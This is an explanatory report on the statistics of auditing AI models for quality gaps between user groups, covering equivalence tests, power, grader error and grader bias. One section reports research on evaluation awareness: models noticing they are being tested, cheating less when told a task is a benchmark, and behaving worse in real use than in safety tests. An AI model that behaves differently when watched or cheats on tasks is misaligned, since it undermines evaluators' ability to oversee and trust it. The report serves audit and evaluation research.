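The beekeepers' interval is 6.6 points wide, too wide to fit inside the 4-point equivalence zone. With that many discordant pairs, 200 tasks could not have shown equivalence, whatever the measured gap.

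For two separate groups with the same rate of correct answers p, the number of responses needed per group is:

n = (z_α + z_{β/2})² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

Here z_α is 1.645. At 80% power, the test may fail 20% of the time. When the true gap is zero, those failures split evenly between the two ends of the margin, so z_{β/2} is the value for 10%, or 1.28. If both groups get 90% correct answers and the margin is two points, n = 8.57 × 0.18 / 0.02², or about 3,850. The 90% interval then extends 1.1 points on either side of the measured gap, so the measured gap must be within 0.9 points of zero for the interval to fit inside the margin.

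That is almost the same as the 3,840 responses needed to detect a drop from 90% to 88%, but it is enough only if the true gap is exactly zero. If one group's accuracy is really one point lower, showing that the gap is below two points takes about 11,600 responses per group. Pairing also reduces the sample needed here, to about 2,140 tasks with 10% discordance and no true gap.

The margin should be based on the consequences of a flaw, and a margin that suits common errors can be far too wide for rare ones. Two points is a modest change to a 10% flaw rate, but it would let a 1% rate of serious security weaknesses triple. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, uses a margin of ten points to check that the two languages are equally hard, and all 12 models passed. On a subset of 900 matched puzzles, four of the models performed significantly differently in the two languages,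 by at most 4.8 points. The ten-point margin matches the tolerance the benchmark uses for its difficulty levels, but in an audit of user groups it would allow a flaw rate to double from 10% to 20%.

The claim that *no* group has a meaningful gap requires every group to pass. It needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim can be wrong only if a group with a meaningful gap passes its own 5% test. However, requiring every group to pass lowers power. If ten groups have no gap and each independently has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only about 11% of the time. Restoring 80% power for the whole claim takes about 1.8 times as many responses per group.

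### Certified violations and warnings

A regulator may instead need to show that a gap exceeds what the rules allow. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes *violation certification*, used for formal findings, from *sensitivity screening*, used for early warning.

Certifying a disparity depends on the lower confidence bound for the gap. Suppose the tolerance is two points and the standard error is one. A measured gap of five points has a lower bound of about 3.4, which is enough to certify a violation. A measured gap of three points has a lower bound of about 1.4, which is evidence of a disparity but not of one beyond the tolerance. A measured gap of one point has a lower bound of zero, which is not enough to certify any disparity.

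Screening accepts more false alarms near the tolerance in return for missing fewer violations. Tang and colleagues adapt the threshold to the data, but a simpler rule, which warns whenever the measured gap exceeds two points, illustrates the trade-off:

| True gap | Chance of certifying a violation | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.4% | 16% |
| 2 points | 5% | 50% |
| 3 points | 26% | 84% |
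| 4 points | 64% | 98% |

A warning therefore justifies collecting more data, but not making an accusation. Certification misses a three-point gap about three times in four, so the absence of a certified violation does not show that the model complies. To show compliance, the *upper* bound has to be below the tolerance. The tester must also choose the adverse direction in advance, because the certification test does not detect a gap that favours the group.

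### Rare and severe flaws

If a model's true rate of severe flaws is p, it produces none in n independent responses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who finds no severe flaws can therefore use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit on the rate, which is known as the *rule of three*. The limit is about 1% for 300 responses and about 0.1% for 3,000. A single flaw among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

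Ordinary formulas don't work when neither group has any failures. If each group has 300 responses without a failure, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and the model passes any equivalence test. Yet the true failure rate could be close to 1% in one group and zero in the other. That upper limit rises to about 5% if the 300 responses come from 60 tasks run five times each and the runs of a task always agree.

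In one experiment, Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical answers in the conversation before each new medical question, as though the model, Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B, had written them. The model answered 194 of the questions, and the grader labelled none of its answers harmful. By the rule of three, the rate of answers labelled harmful could still be as high as 1.5%. The grader recognised only 77% of known harmful answers, which raises the limit for harmful answers to about 2%. This limit doesn't cover the 46 questions the model left unanswered.

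### Planning for a null result

A power calculation changed the design of *Qistas*, a fairness protocol whose first version covers Iraq's social groups. One of its tests compares how often a model refuses two requests that differ only in the group they name. The original plan had 30 such pairs. If nine of them (30%) were discordant, meaning the model refused exactly one of the two requests, the test would have 80% power only if about 91% of those refusals fell on the same group.

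The designers therefore raised the number to 50 pairs, which gives 15 discordant pairs and lowers the smallest detectable split to 84:16. That split is still equivalent to a gap of about 20 percentage points in refusal rates. Detecting a 75:25 split would take about 30 discordant pairs, or 60% of the 50 pairs.

*Qistas* also runs formal tests only on results pooled across subject areas. For single areas, which have 30 to 40 pairs each, it reports confidence intervals without tests, and it labels anything with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample". It postponed its hypotheses about answer quality because it had neither a scoring guide nor independent raters.

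The protocol requires every null result to appear with the smallest effect the test could have detected. Reporting that effect size helps readers, but it isn't an equivalence test, because at 80% power the test still misses an effect of that size one time in five. The confidence interval shows which gaps the data rule out.

### Planting a known loss

A faulty procedure is more dangerous in an equivalence test than in a search for gaps. A grader that passes every response will find no difference between any groups, and with enough responses the result will look precise. To guard against this, the tester can run a *positive control*, which means lowering the quality of one group's responses by a known amount and checking that the procedure detects the gap.

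In the beekeepers' test, the tester could take 2,000 tasks and swap 40 of the sound programs written with the cue for versions with a known flaw. The measured gap should rise by two points. If it rises by only one, the grader is missing half of the planted flaws. This checks only the grading and the analysis. To include the model's responses, the tester could send a random tenth of the cued tasks to a weaker model whose flaw rate is 20 points higher, which also adds two points to the gap. The planted loss should be about as large as the margin, because finding a 20-point loss doesn't show that the procedure can find a two-point one.

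*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) combined these checks to test whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. A model grader marked answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. Before the run, Kaplan fixed a margin of 0.3 points. The null test compared two ordinary runs of the same model and found a difference of −0.05. A second null condition used a faster method that in theory leaves answer quality unchanged. During development, this condition exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

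The positive controls were two shortcuts that skip some of the model's computation. In earlier trials they had lowered scores by 0.59 and 1.05 points. This time they lowered scores by 1.07 and 1.67 points, partly because the new prompts included harder problems. The procedure correctly found that both shortcuts lowered scores and that the second lowered them more, but the size of the loss on one set of tasks did not reliably predict its size on another.

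Storing the model's weights at four-bit precision instead of sixteen changed the average score by +0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.12, well inside the 0.3-point margin. Kaplan also describes the four-bit model as indistinguishable from the original on Chinese text at the same margin. However, the measured loss there was 0.16 on only 40 prompts, and the 90% interval extends to a loss of about 0.38, so the result is undecided by his own rule.

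Kaplan later adapted the method to *disposition drift*, a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it declines to expand its own resources. To plant an effect, he trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. When all the answers were harmful, the share of acceptable replies to questions about self-interest fell by 12 percentage points. The smallest drift detectable with these questions ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings.

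Kaplan did not fix a margin before measuring in the drift study. For each null result, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, and leaves readers to decide whether that range is narrow enough. The range was ±3 points for the copy trained on 75% harmful answers, which reasoned step by step before replying. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, that copy's rate of acceptable replies was 30 points lower than that of the copy trained only on correct advice. The ±3-point result held only with reasoning on, so an audit should state the settings it used and test any others that users will encounter.

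### Opposite gaps on different tasks

An average gap of zero can also hide large gaps in opposite directions. Suppose a cue raises the flaw rate from 10% to 14% on programs that handle passwords and lowers it from 10% to 6% on algorithm puzzles. If each type makes up half of the test, the overall flaw rate is 10% with or without the cue, and a large enough test will show equivalence. But a client who only needs programs that handle passwords gets 40% more flawed programs with the cue.

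In Kaplan's study of output quality, one shortcut has a copy of the model that needs less compute draft the text, which the full model then checks leniently. The average change was −0.02 points, well inside the margin. But scores fell by 0.31 on Chinese text and rose by 0.21 on hard problems, and only the fall was significant on its own. It was also the only significant result among the 20 by-subject results from the four conditions that passed the overall equivalence test. Chance alone would produce about one, so the pattern may not be real. A preliminary run of the drift study shows more clearly that an average can hide changes. The overall score across seven dispositions did not move, although two of them shifted clearly enough for Kaplan to retest them with new questions.

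To claim that no kind of task has a meaningful gap, the tester has to run an equivalence test on each kind. With five kinds of task, a two-point margin and separate groups, each test needs about 3,850 responses per group, or 19,250 per group across all five. The tester needs still more responses to have a high chance that all five tests pass.

### When the model recognises the test

A null result is useful to the public only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use as in the test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

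A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour.

Two experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model and on the test's apparent purpose. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single artificial task.

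*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test at OpenAI with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether models heed warnings. Models that guessed this succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

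None of this research measured quality gaps between user groups. Pairing cancels any change that affects both versions of a task equally, but the group cue itself may reveal the test's purpose in only one version. For example, a programming request that mentions the client's religion for no reason looks like a fairness test. A model might take more care with it than with the same request without the cue, which could hide a gap that exists in ordinary use. *Qistas* forbids prompts that name what the test measures, yet a review of its first 25 groups of prompts found three that broke this rule, including one that asked for "the same depth and style".

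Kaplan looked for signs of this problem in his drift study. Two model graders gave his questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, but drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests. This is mildly reassuring about those questions and two small models, but he doesn't rule out an effect.

To reduce the risk that the model recognizes the test, a tester can use real requests in which the group appears naturally, for example in a letterhead or a file name. The tester can also measure the effect by running both versions of each task again with a line stating that this is a test of fairness. If the gap changes, the original result depends on whether the model recognizes the test. This check needs a large sample because it compares two gaps. With 10% discordance, detecting a two-point change in the gap takes about 3,900 tasks in four versions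 each, or roughly 15,700 responses, which is four times as many responses as detecting a two-point gap.

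## How do grading errors create, shrink or hide a gap between groups?

The sample sizes so far assume a perfect grader, but model graders miss some flaws and flag some sound responses. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real flaws it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of sound responses it passes.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 100 of 1,000 responses contain a flaw. The grader catches 90 of the 100 flaws and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound responses. It therefore reports 135 flaws, a rate of 13.5% instead of 10%, and a third of its flags are false. For a true flaw rate p, the general formula is:

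measured flaw rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same grader can overstate a low flaw rate and understate a high one. This grader produces as many false alarms as missed flaws when one response in three is flawed. Below that rate it produces more false alarms than missed flaws, and above it fewer.

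### Equal errors shrink the gap

Rearranging the formula shows what happens to a gap:

measured flaw rate = J × p + (1 − specificity)

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags sound and flawed responses equally often. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, the term (1 − specificity) cancels when the tester subtracts one measured rate from the other:

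measured gap = J × true gap

The grader in the example has J = 0.85. It measures true flaw rates of 10% and 12% as 13.5% and 15.2%, which shrinks the gap from 2 percentage points to 1.7.

Medical statisticians call this *non-differential misclassification*. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) gives an example from a trial of sildenafil (Viagra). A questionnaire classified 48% of treated men and 14% of men on placebo as having normal function, a difference of 34 points. The questionnaire also had a J of 0.85, and correcting for its errors raises the difference to about 40 points.

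Grading error that is equal in both groups multiplies the required sample by roughly 1/J², because the sample needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap. In *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023) describe a trial that fits this rule well. A language model read the notes of 2,512 hospital patients to find out whether a clinician had recorded a discussion about the goals of their care. With perfect reading, the trial could have detected a difference of 5.4 percentage points with 80% power. With the model's sensitivity of 82.5% and specificity of 89.2%, the smallest detectable difference was 7.6 points. This is 1.41 times as large, close to the 1/J of 1.39, and equivalent to losing about half the sample.

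The trial's designers expected about a third of patients to have the recorded discussion. When flaws are rarer, the rule can be far too optimistic. The table applies the formula for two separate groups to true flaw rates of 10% and 12%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | 1/J² | Responses needed per group | Increase over a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 3,840 | – |
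| 90% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.2 | 4,320 | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 90% | 0.90 | 1.2 | 7,720 | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 95% | 0.85 | 1.4 | 6,670 | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 2.8 | 21,280 | 5.5 times |

The second and third graders have the same J, but the one that raises false alarms needs almost twice as many responses. False alarms push the measured rate towards 50%, where pass-or-fail results are noisiest. The effect is worst for rare, severe flaws. With the grader that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a rise in the flaw rate from 1% to 2% appears as a rise from 5.9% to 6.7%. Detecting it takes about 12,800 responses per group, compared with 2,300 for a perfect grader.

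Grading errors hurt paired tests even more, because an error can turn a pair of equally good responses into a discordant pair. Without grading errors, the paired test needs 1,950 tasks to detect a two-point gap with 10% discordance. If the same grader errs independently on the two versions of each task, measured discordance rises to almost 18%, and about half of those discordant pairs do not really differ. The test then needs about 4,800 tasks, or fewer if the grader tends to make the same mistake on both versions.

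Shrinkage also makes an equivalence test too easy to pass. With a grader whose J is 0.6, a true gap of three points would appear as 1.8 points, which is inside a two-point margin. A tester who knows J should multiply the margin by it, here reducing it from two points to 1.2.

Graded scores, such as completeness, follow similar rules. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that a grader that marks every response half a point too low leaves the gap between groups unchanged. The gap does change if the grader marks only one group's responses too low.

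### Unequal errors can create or hide a gap

Grading error is *differential* when the grader's sensitivity or specificity differs between groups. The next table shows two cases, with 1,000 responses per row. The comparison group has a true flaw rate of 20%, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for that group. Each other row changes either sensitivity or specificity.

| Group | Flawed responses | Flaws caught | Sound responses flagged | Measured flaw rate |
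|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 200 | 180 | 40 | 22.0% |
| Same true flaw rate, specificity 92% | 200 | 180 | 64 | 24.4% |
| True flaw rate 24%, sensitivity 75% | 240 | 180 | 38 | 21.8% |

In the second row, the model serves both groups equally well, but the grader reports a gap of 2.4 points. In the third row, the group's true rate of flawed responses is four points higher than the comparison group's, but the grader misses so many of them that the group appears to do slightly better.

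Let p₂ be the true flaw rate in the second group, and let J describe the grader's performance on the comparison group. The measured gap is then:

measured gap = J × true gap + (change in sensitivity) × p₂ − (change in specificity) × (1 − p₂)

Each change is the second group's value minus the comparison group's. In the false-gap case, the true gap is zero and the last term contributes 0.03 × 0.80, or 2.4 points. In the hidden-gap case, the true gap contributes 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 points, and the loss of sensitivity removes 0.15 × 24 = 3.6 points, leaving −0.2 points.

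In this formula, a change in specificity usually matters more than an equal change in sensitivity, because it affects the sound responses, which are usually the majority, rather than the flawed ones. If the beekeepers and their comparison group both had a true flaw rate of 10%, a three-point loss of specificity for one group would create a gap of 2.7 points, almost as large as the three points measured in that test. A three-point change in sensitivity would shift the result by only 0.3 points.

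A grader can have the same J for two groups and still bias the measured gap between them. If it is stricter with one group, so that sensitivity rises from 90% to 93% and specificity falls from 95% to 92%, J is 0.85 for both groups, but that group's measured flaw rate rises by three percentage points, whatever its true rate.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which unequal grading error reverses a result. A company changes its customer-support model, and the share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%. The grader looks for good answers instead of flaws, so its sensitivity is the share of good answers it recognises. For the old version, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%. If sensitivity is three points lower for the new version and specificity is the same, the real gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Equal error would have shrunk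 the gain to 1.7 points, and the three-point drop in sensitivity subtracts another 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points.

Reversals also happen with real graders. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two models grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, which has an answer key. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen by the answer key, but the graders placed it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Their J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. In mathematics, Gemma was 0.3 points ahead, but the graders placed it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind. These intervals also excluded zero, although the differences in J were not statistically significant.

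Fiedler compared two different models, and a grader would probably be less likely to treat one model's responses to two user groups so differently. Whether graders share the biases they are supposed to measure needs separate evidence. Error rates also don't necessarily differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model's errors in predicting people's judgements depended on their demographic group. In one dataset the model mispredicted 38% of Black evaluators' labels and 23% to 30% of other ethnic groups' labels, but none of the study's 21 tests remained significant after Bonferroni correction.

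### Larger samples make a false gap look more certain

Grading more responses reduces random error but not a grader's bias. The table uses the earlier example of a false gap of 2.4 points, with separate groups and a true gap of zero.

| Responses per group | Typical 95% interval for the gap | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −5.9 to 10.7 points | 9% |
| 1,000 | −1.3 to 6.1 | 25% |
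| 5,000 | 0.7 to 4.1 | 81% |
| 20,000 | 1.6 to 3.2 | over 99.9% |

With a fair grader, every figure in the last column would be 5%. At 20,000 responses per group, the typical p-value is about one in a hundred million, small enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 groups. The correction doesn't help because it only protects against chance differences, and this gap comes from the grader's bias.

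Conversely, a grader that hides a gap can make unequal groups appear equal. At 20,000 responses per group, the hidden four-point gap would typically produce a 90% interval from −0.9 to 0.5 points, so the groups would pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study. A large audit therefore needs a grader that is more similarly accurate across groups than a small audit does, because there is less random error to hide the grader's bias.

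### A grader with a high score and an inflated comparison

Researchers often defend a grader with one overall score. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested whether this is enough. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Some prompts asked the model to reconsider its answer, and others put pressure on it, for example by insisting that the film was real. A response counted as flawed if it made a specific claim about the invented subject. An automatic grader used fixed rules to find these claims and sent ambiguous responses to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

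Crayton compared the automatic grades with those of a reference rater, Mistral Large 3, on a balanced sample of 288 responses, and the two agreed on 92.4%. The grader's F1 score, which combines the share of flaws caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.916 out of 1. But the errors were spread unevenly across the six kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Sound responses flagged | Flaws missed | Shift in measured flaw rate |
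|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 (33.3%) | 0 of 27 | +14.6 points |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | 3 of 10 | −4.2 |
| Neutral (asks the model to reconsider) | 1 of 25 (4.0%) | 0 of 23 | +2.1 |
| Existence (allows a hypothetical answer) | 3 of 32 (9.4%) | 1 of 16 | +4.2 |
| Confidence (insists that the subject exists) | 5 of 28 (17.9%) | 0 of 20 | +10.4 |
| Authority | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 0 of 28 | +2.1 |

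In this sample, grading error would shift a comparison between the first two prompts by almost 19 points. However, each row contains only 48 responses, and the differences in false-positive rates were not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The table shows that a grader can have a high F1 score even when its error rates are very unequal, but it doesn't establish that this grader's true rates differ.

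A second audit gives stronger evidence because it checks the comparison directly. Crayton had the reference rater grade responses to different prompts for each of 300 combinations of model and question. According to the automatic grader, a prompt that expressed certainty about the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than the neutral prompt. With the reference grades, the difference was 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8), so the automatic grader had overstated it by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8).

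The same grader distorted two other comparisons much less. The Confidence prompt's excess over the neutral prompt fell from 11.3 to 7.0 points and remained significant. The difference between the Confidence prompt and one that told the model to assume the subject existed barely changed, from −16.3 to −16.7 points. A grader can be adequate for one comparison and misleading for another in the same study.

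Crayton also tried to correct the comparison between the Confidence and neutral prompts, using the grader's sensitivity and specificity estimated from the 48 responses per prompt. The correction reduced the 11.3-point difference to 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points. The estimates of the grader's error rates were too imprecise for a useful correction. Better use of calibration labels can reduce this problem.

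Smaller differences in grading error between groups take more trusted labels to detect. Crayton calculates that about 20 sound responses per prompt would be enough to distinguish error rates of 2.6% and 33.3%, but distinguishing 20% from 30% would take about 292. An audit of small quality gaps has to rule out much smaller differences. By the same formula, distinguishing specificities of 95% and 93% takes about 2,200 sound responses per group, more than half the 3,840 responses per group that the tester would need to detect a two-point quality gap with trusted labels alone.

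The study's main weakness is that its reference raters, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, were themselves language models. They disagreed on only 4.75% of 1,200 labels, and both found a 2.3-point difference in the first comparison, but they may share a mistake. Crayton collected no human labels, so the 7.0 points measure how far the automatic grader differed from another model, not necessarily how far it was from the truth. Changing just seven labels would have reduced the 2.3-point difference to zero.

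### Errors from the task mix and from the system graded

A grader can distort a comparison even if it treats both groups identically on every task. In the earlier example, a cue changes the flaw rate from 10% to 14% on password programs and from 10% to 6% on puzzles. With 500 tasks of each type per group, both groups receive 100 flawed programs. The grader never flags a sound program, but it catches 50% of the flaws in password programs and 90% of those in puzzles.

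Without the cue, the grader catches 25 + 45 = 70 flaws. With it, the grader catches 35 + 27 = 62. The cue appears to reduce the flaw rate by 0.8 points, although the true rates are equal and the grader has no preference between the groups. The grader's overall sensitivity is 70% without the cue and 62% with it only because the groups' flaws fall on different tasks, so hiding the group from the grader would not remove this error.

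*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how much grading error comes from the task mix and how much is specific to the system being graded. It used 35 public coding agents, which are models that edit software, and 250 real software problems. The software's own tests showed whether each repair worked. Three model graders (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) read the repairs without running the tests.

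Li chose 20 pairs of successive agent versions in advance and compared each pair using the three graders, for a total of 60 comparisons. Li estimated the task-mix error from each grader's verdicts on other agents' repairs of the same problem with the same test result. Li used these verdicts to predict the gap a grader would report if it had no agent-specific error, including the shrinkage that equal errors cause. Any remaining error is specific to the agents compared.

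The agent-specific error averaged 6.4 percentage points in size, and the task-mix error 3.5. They often offset each other, so the total error averaged only 3.8 points. Some of the agent-specific figure is random noise. On a separate set of web tasks, it averaged 4.0 points, while simulated graders with no such error still averaged 2.5. But noise doesn't explain all of it, because Li found statistically detectable differential error in 32 of the 60 coding comparisons after correcting for multiple testing. Simulated graders without agent-specific error produced it in only about 1% of comparisons.

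All three graders were more likely to accept a failed repair if it came from a more capable agent. They still ranked the 35 agents reasonably well, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the test results, but they were much less reliable in close comparisons. In eight of the 60, the grades showed a significant improvement that the tests did not confirm. One change to an agent moved its true success rate by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to 4.4), but two of the graders reported significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. In three other comparisons, the graders missed an improvement that the tests detected.

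A second experiment shows how a difference in habits can become a difference in measured quality. Li had models grade conversations in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as customer-service agents for a shop. A check of the final database showed that GPT-4o had succeeded 9.0 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-6 Sol graded GPT-4o 17.8 points better (interval 11.8 to 24.1).

The company's policy prohibited agents from using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o broke it 0.5 times. The grader, GPT-6 Sol, cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The database check used as the reference didn't test for the rule, so the grader was applying a stricter standard, and it isn't obvious that the stricter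 standard was wrong.

The same problem could arise in an audit of user groups. A grader instructed to fail replies with unnecessary text may mark down replies that open with a greeting such as "Namaste", even when the code is equally good. A tester has to decide before grading whether such text counts as a flaw.

Li's figures come from agents that differed in capability, so they are not estimates for user groups. An audit of group cues compares one model with itself, which probably makes agent-specific error smaller. The software tests are also imperfect. A separate model reviewed repairs that had failed the tests but that most of the graders had accepted, and it disputed the test result for 23% of them. Li had no independent human reviews to settle those cases.

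### What a single accuracy figure can vouch for

Overall accuracy does set a limit on how far grading errors can distort a gap. Suppose the tester has equal numbers of responses from two groups and knows the grader's accuracy across all of them. Grading errors can move each group's measured flaw rate by no more than that group's error rate. In the worst case, all the errors in one group are false alarms and all those in the other are missed flaws, so the two shifts add up:

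largest possible distortion = 2 × (1 − overall accuracy)

A grader with 95% accuracy could distort the gap by up to 10 points. If the measured gap is 20 points, the real gap in those responses is at least 10. If the measured gap is three points, the accuracy figure alone doesn't establish which group received the better responses. The grader would need 99.5% accuracy to guarantee a distortion of at most one point. The distortion is usually well below the limit, but overall accuracy doesn't show how far below.

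A useless grader can also have high accuracy. If 10% of responses are flawed, a grader that passes everything is 90% accurate, but its J is zero. These figures also apply only to the kind of responses on which the tester measured them. In Crayton's study, the grader's F1 score was 0.916 on the balanced sample but 0.669 on 550 responses chosen to include many difficult cases.

Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each group is more informative. In the most direct check, used in Crayton's second audit, a reference rater grades both versions of the same tasks and the tester compares the resulting gap with the automatic grader's. Even with 300 matched pairs, the interval for the grader's distortion extended almost six points on either side of the estimate. At the same level of noise, narrowing it to one point on either side would take about 10,000 pairs.

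## Do model graders share the biases they are used to measure?

A model grader can share a bias with the model it grades in three ways. The group cue in the prompt may change the grader's verdict. If the tester removes the cue, the response may still carry traces of the group, such as a greeting, a dialect or a name, and these may also affect the verdict. Or the grader may have the same knowledge gaps as the graded model and so miss the weaknesses or omissions they cause.

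A reaction to cues or traces can exaggerate a gap or hide it, while shared ignorance mostly hides flaws.

### Different labels on the same answer

A researcher can test whether a grader reacts to identity by keeping the work fixed and changing only the description of its author. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 this way. Each model chose the better text in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. It judged every pair twice, for example once with the first author described as educated and the second as uneducated, and once with the labels swapped. A grader that ignored the labels would choose the same text both times.

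For the stories, the table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose the first story when that story carried the first-named label. A negative figure means the model leaned towards the other label.

| Labels compared | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated or uneducated author | 8 | 65 | 46 |
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | 16 | 71 | 14 |
| Human or language model | 16 | 25 | 11 |
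| Old or young author | 8 | 29 | 15 |
| Male or female author | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Black or white author | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Status and date labels had large effects, age labels had a smaller one, and gender and ethnicity labels had little or none. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the raw rates behind one shift on the factual pairs. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as an expert's and the other answer as coming from an unknown source. When the labels were swapped, that fell to 44%.

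These shifts do not estimate grading error in an audit, because the models had to pick a winner and a label could settle a near-tie even where it would not have changed a pass-or-fail grade. The small shifts are also imprecise. If swapping the labels changes ten verdicts out of 100, the 95% interval extends about six points either side. The experiment therefore rules out large effects of gender and ethnicity on these tasks, but not effects of a few points, which matter when measuring a small quality gap.

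Reading the graders' explanations would not have exposed the problem. No model mentioned an author's age when explaining a verdict on the stories, although age shifted the verdicts. On the factual pairs, Qwen3 235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but its choices moved by only three points.

A label can also tell the grader that it wrote the work itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and the models then rated all the selections on seven-point scales. Without labels, seven of the ten rated their own selections higher, but mostly because some models made better selections, which other models also rated highly. The researchers adjusted for quality and each grader's strictness, and excluded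 two models that gave almost everything similar marks. This left a self-preference of 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

The preference returned when the prompt labeled the source of each selection. A selection scored about 4.9 on average when it was labeled as the grader's own and 4.5 when it was labeled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. In an audit of user groups, this bias would largely cancel out because one model writes the responses for both groups. It matters more when an auditor compares gaps across several models.

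Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added a line about the source or author to otherwise unchanged answers and recorded the grader's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. Where the score changed, the added line had shifted the activations in a consistent direction. Adding the same shift while the model read an unlabelled answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from a labelled one restored the original score. Random shifts of equal strength had roughly a tenth of the effect. The identity labels were extreme (one described the author as an extremist), so these results are weak evidence of how a grader would react to an ordinary name or nationality.

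All of these labels describe who wrote the work. In an audit of user groups, a model wrote everything, and the cue describes the person or organisation that made the request. A grader could treat these two kinds of information quite differently. Eloundou and colleagues' grader is closer to the audit setting. It reported harmful stereotypes in nearly any difference when given the users' groups, but it was judging stereotypes rather than flaws.

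### Author names in peer review

Peer review is closer to an audit than choosing between two stories is, because the model scores each paper. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They kept each paper fixed and paired it with an invented author at one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities.

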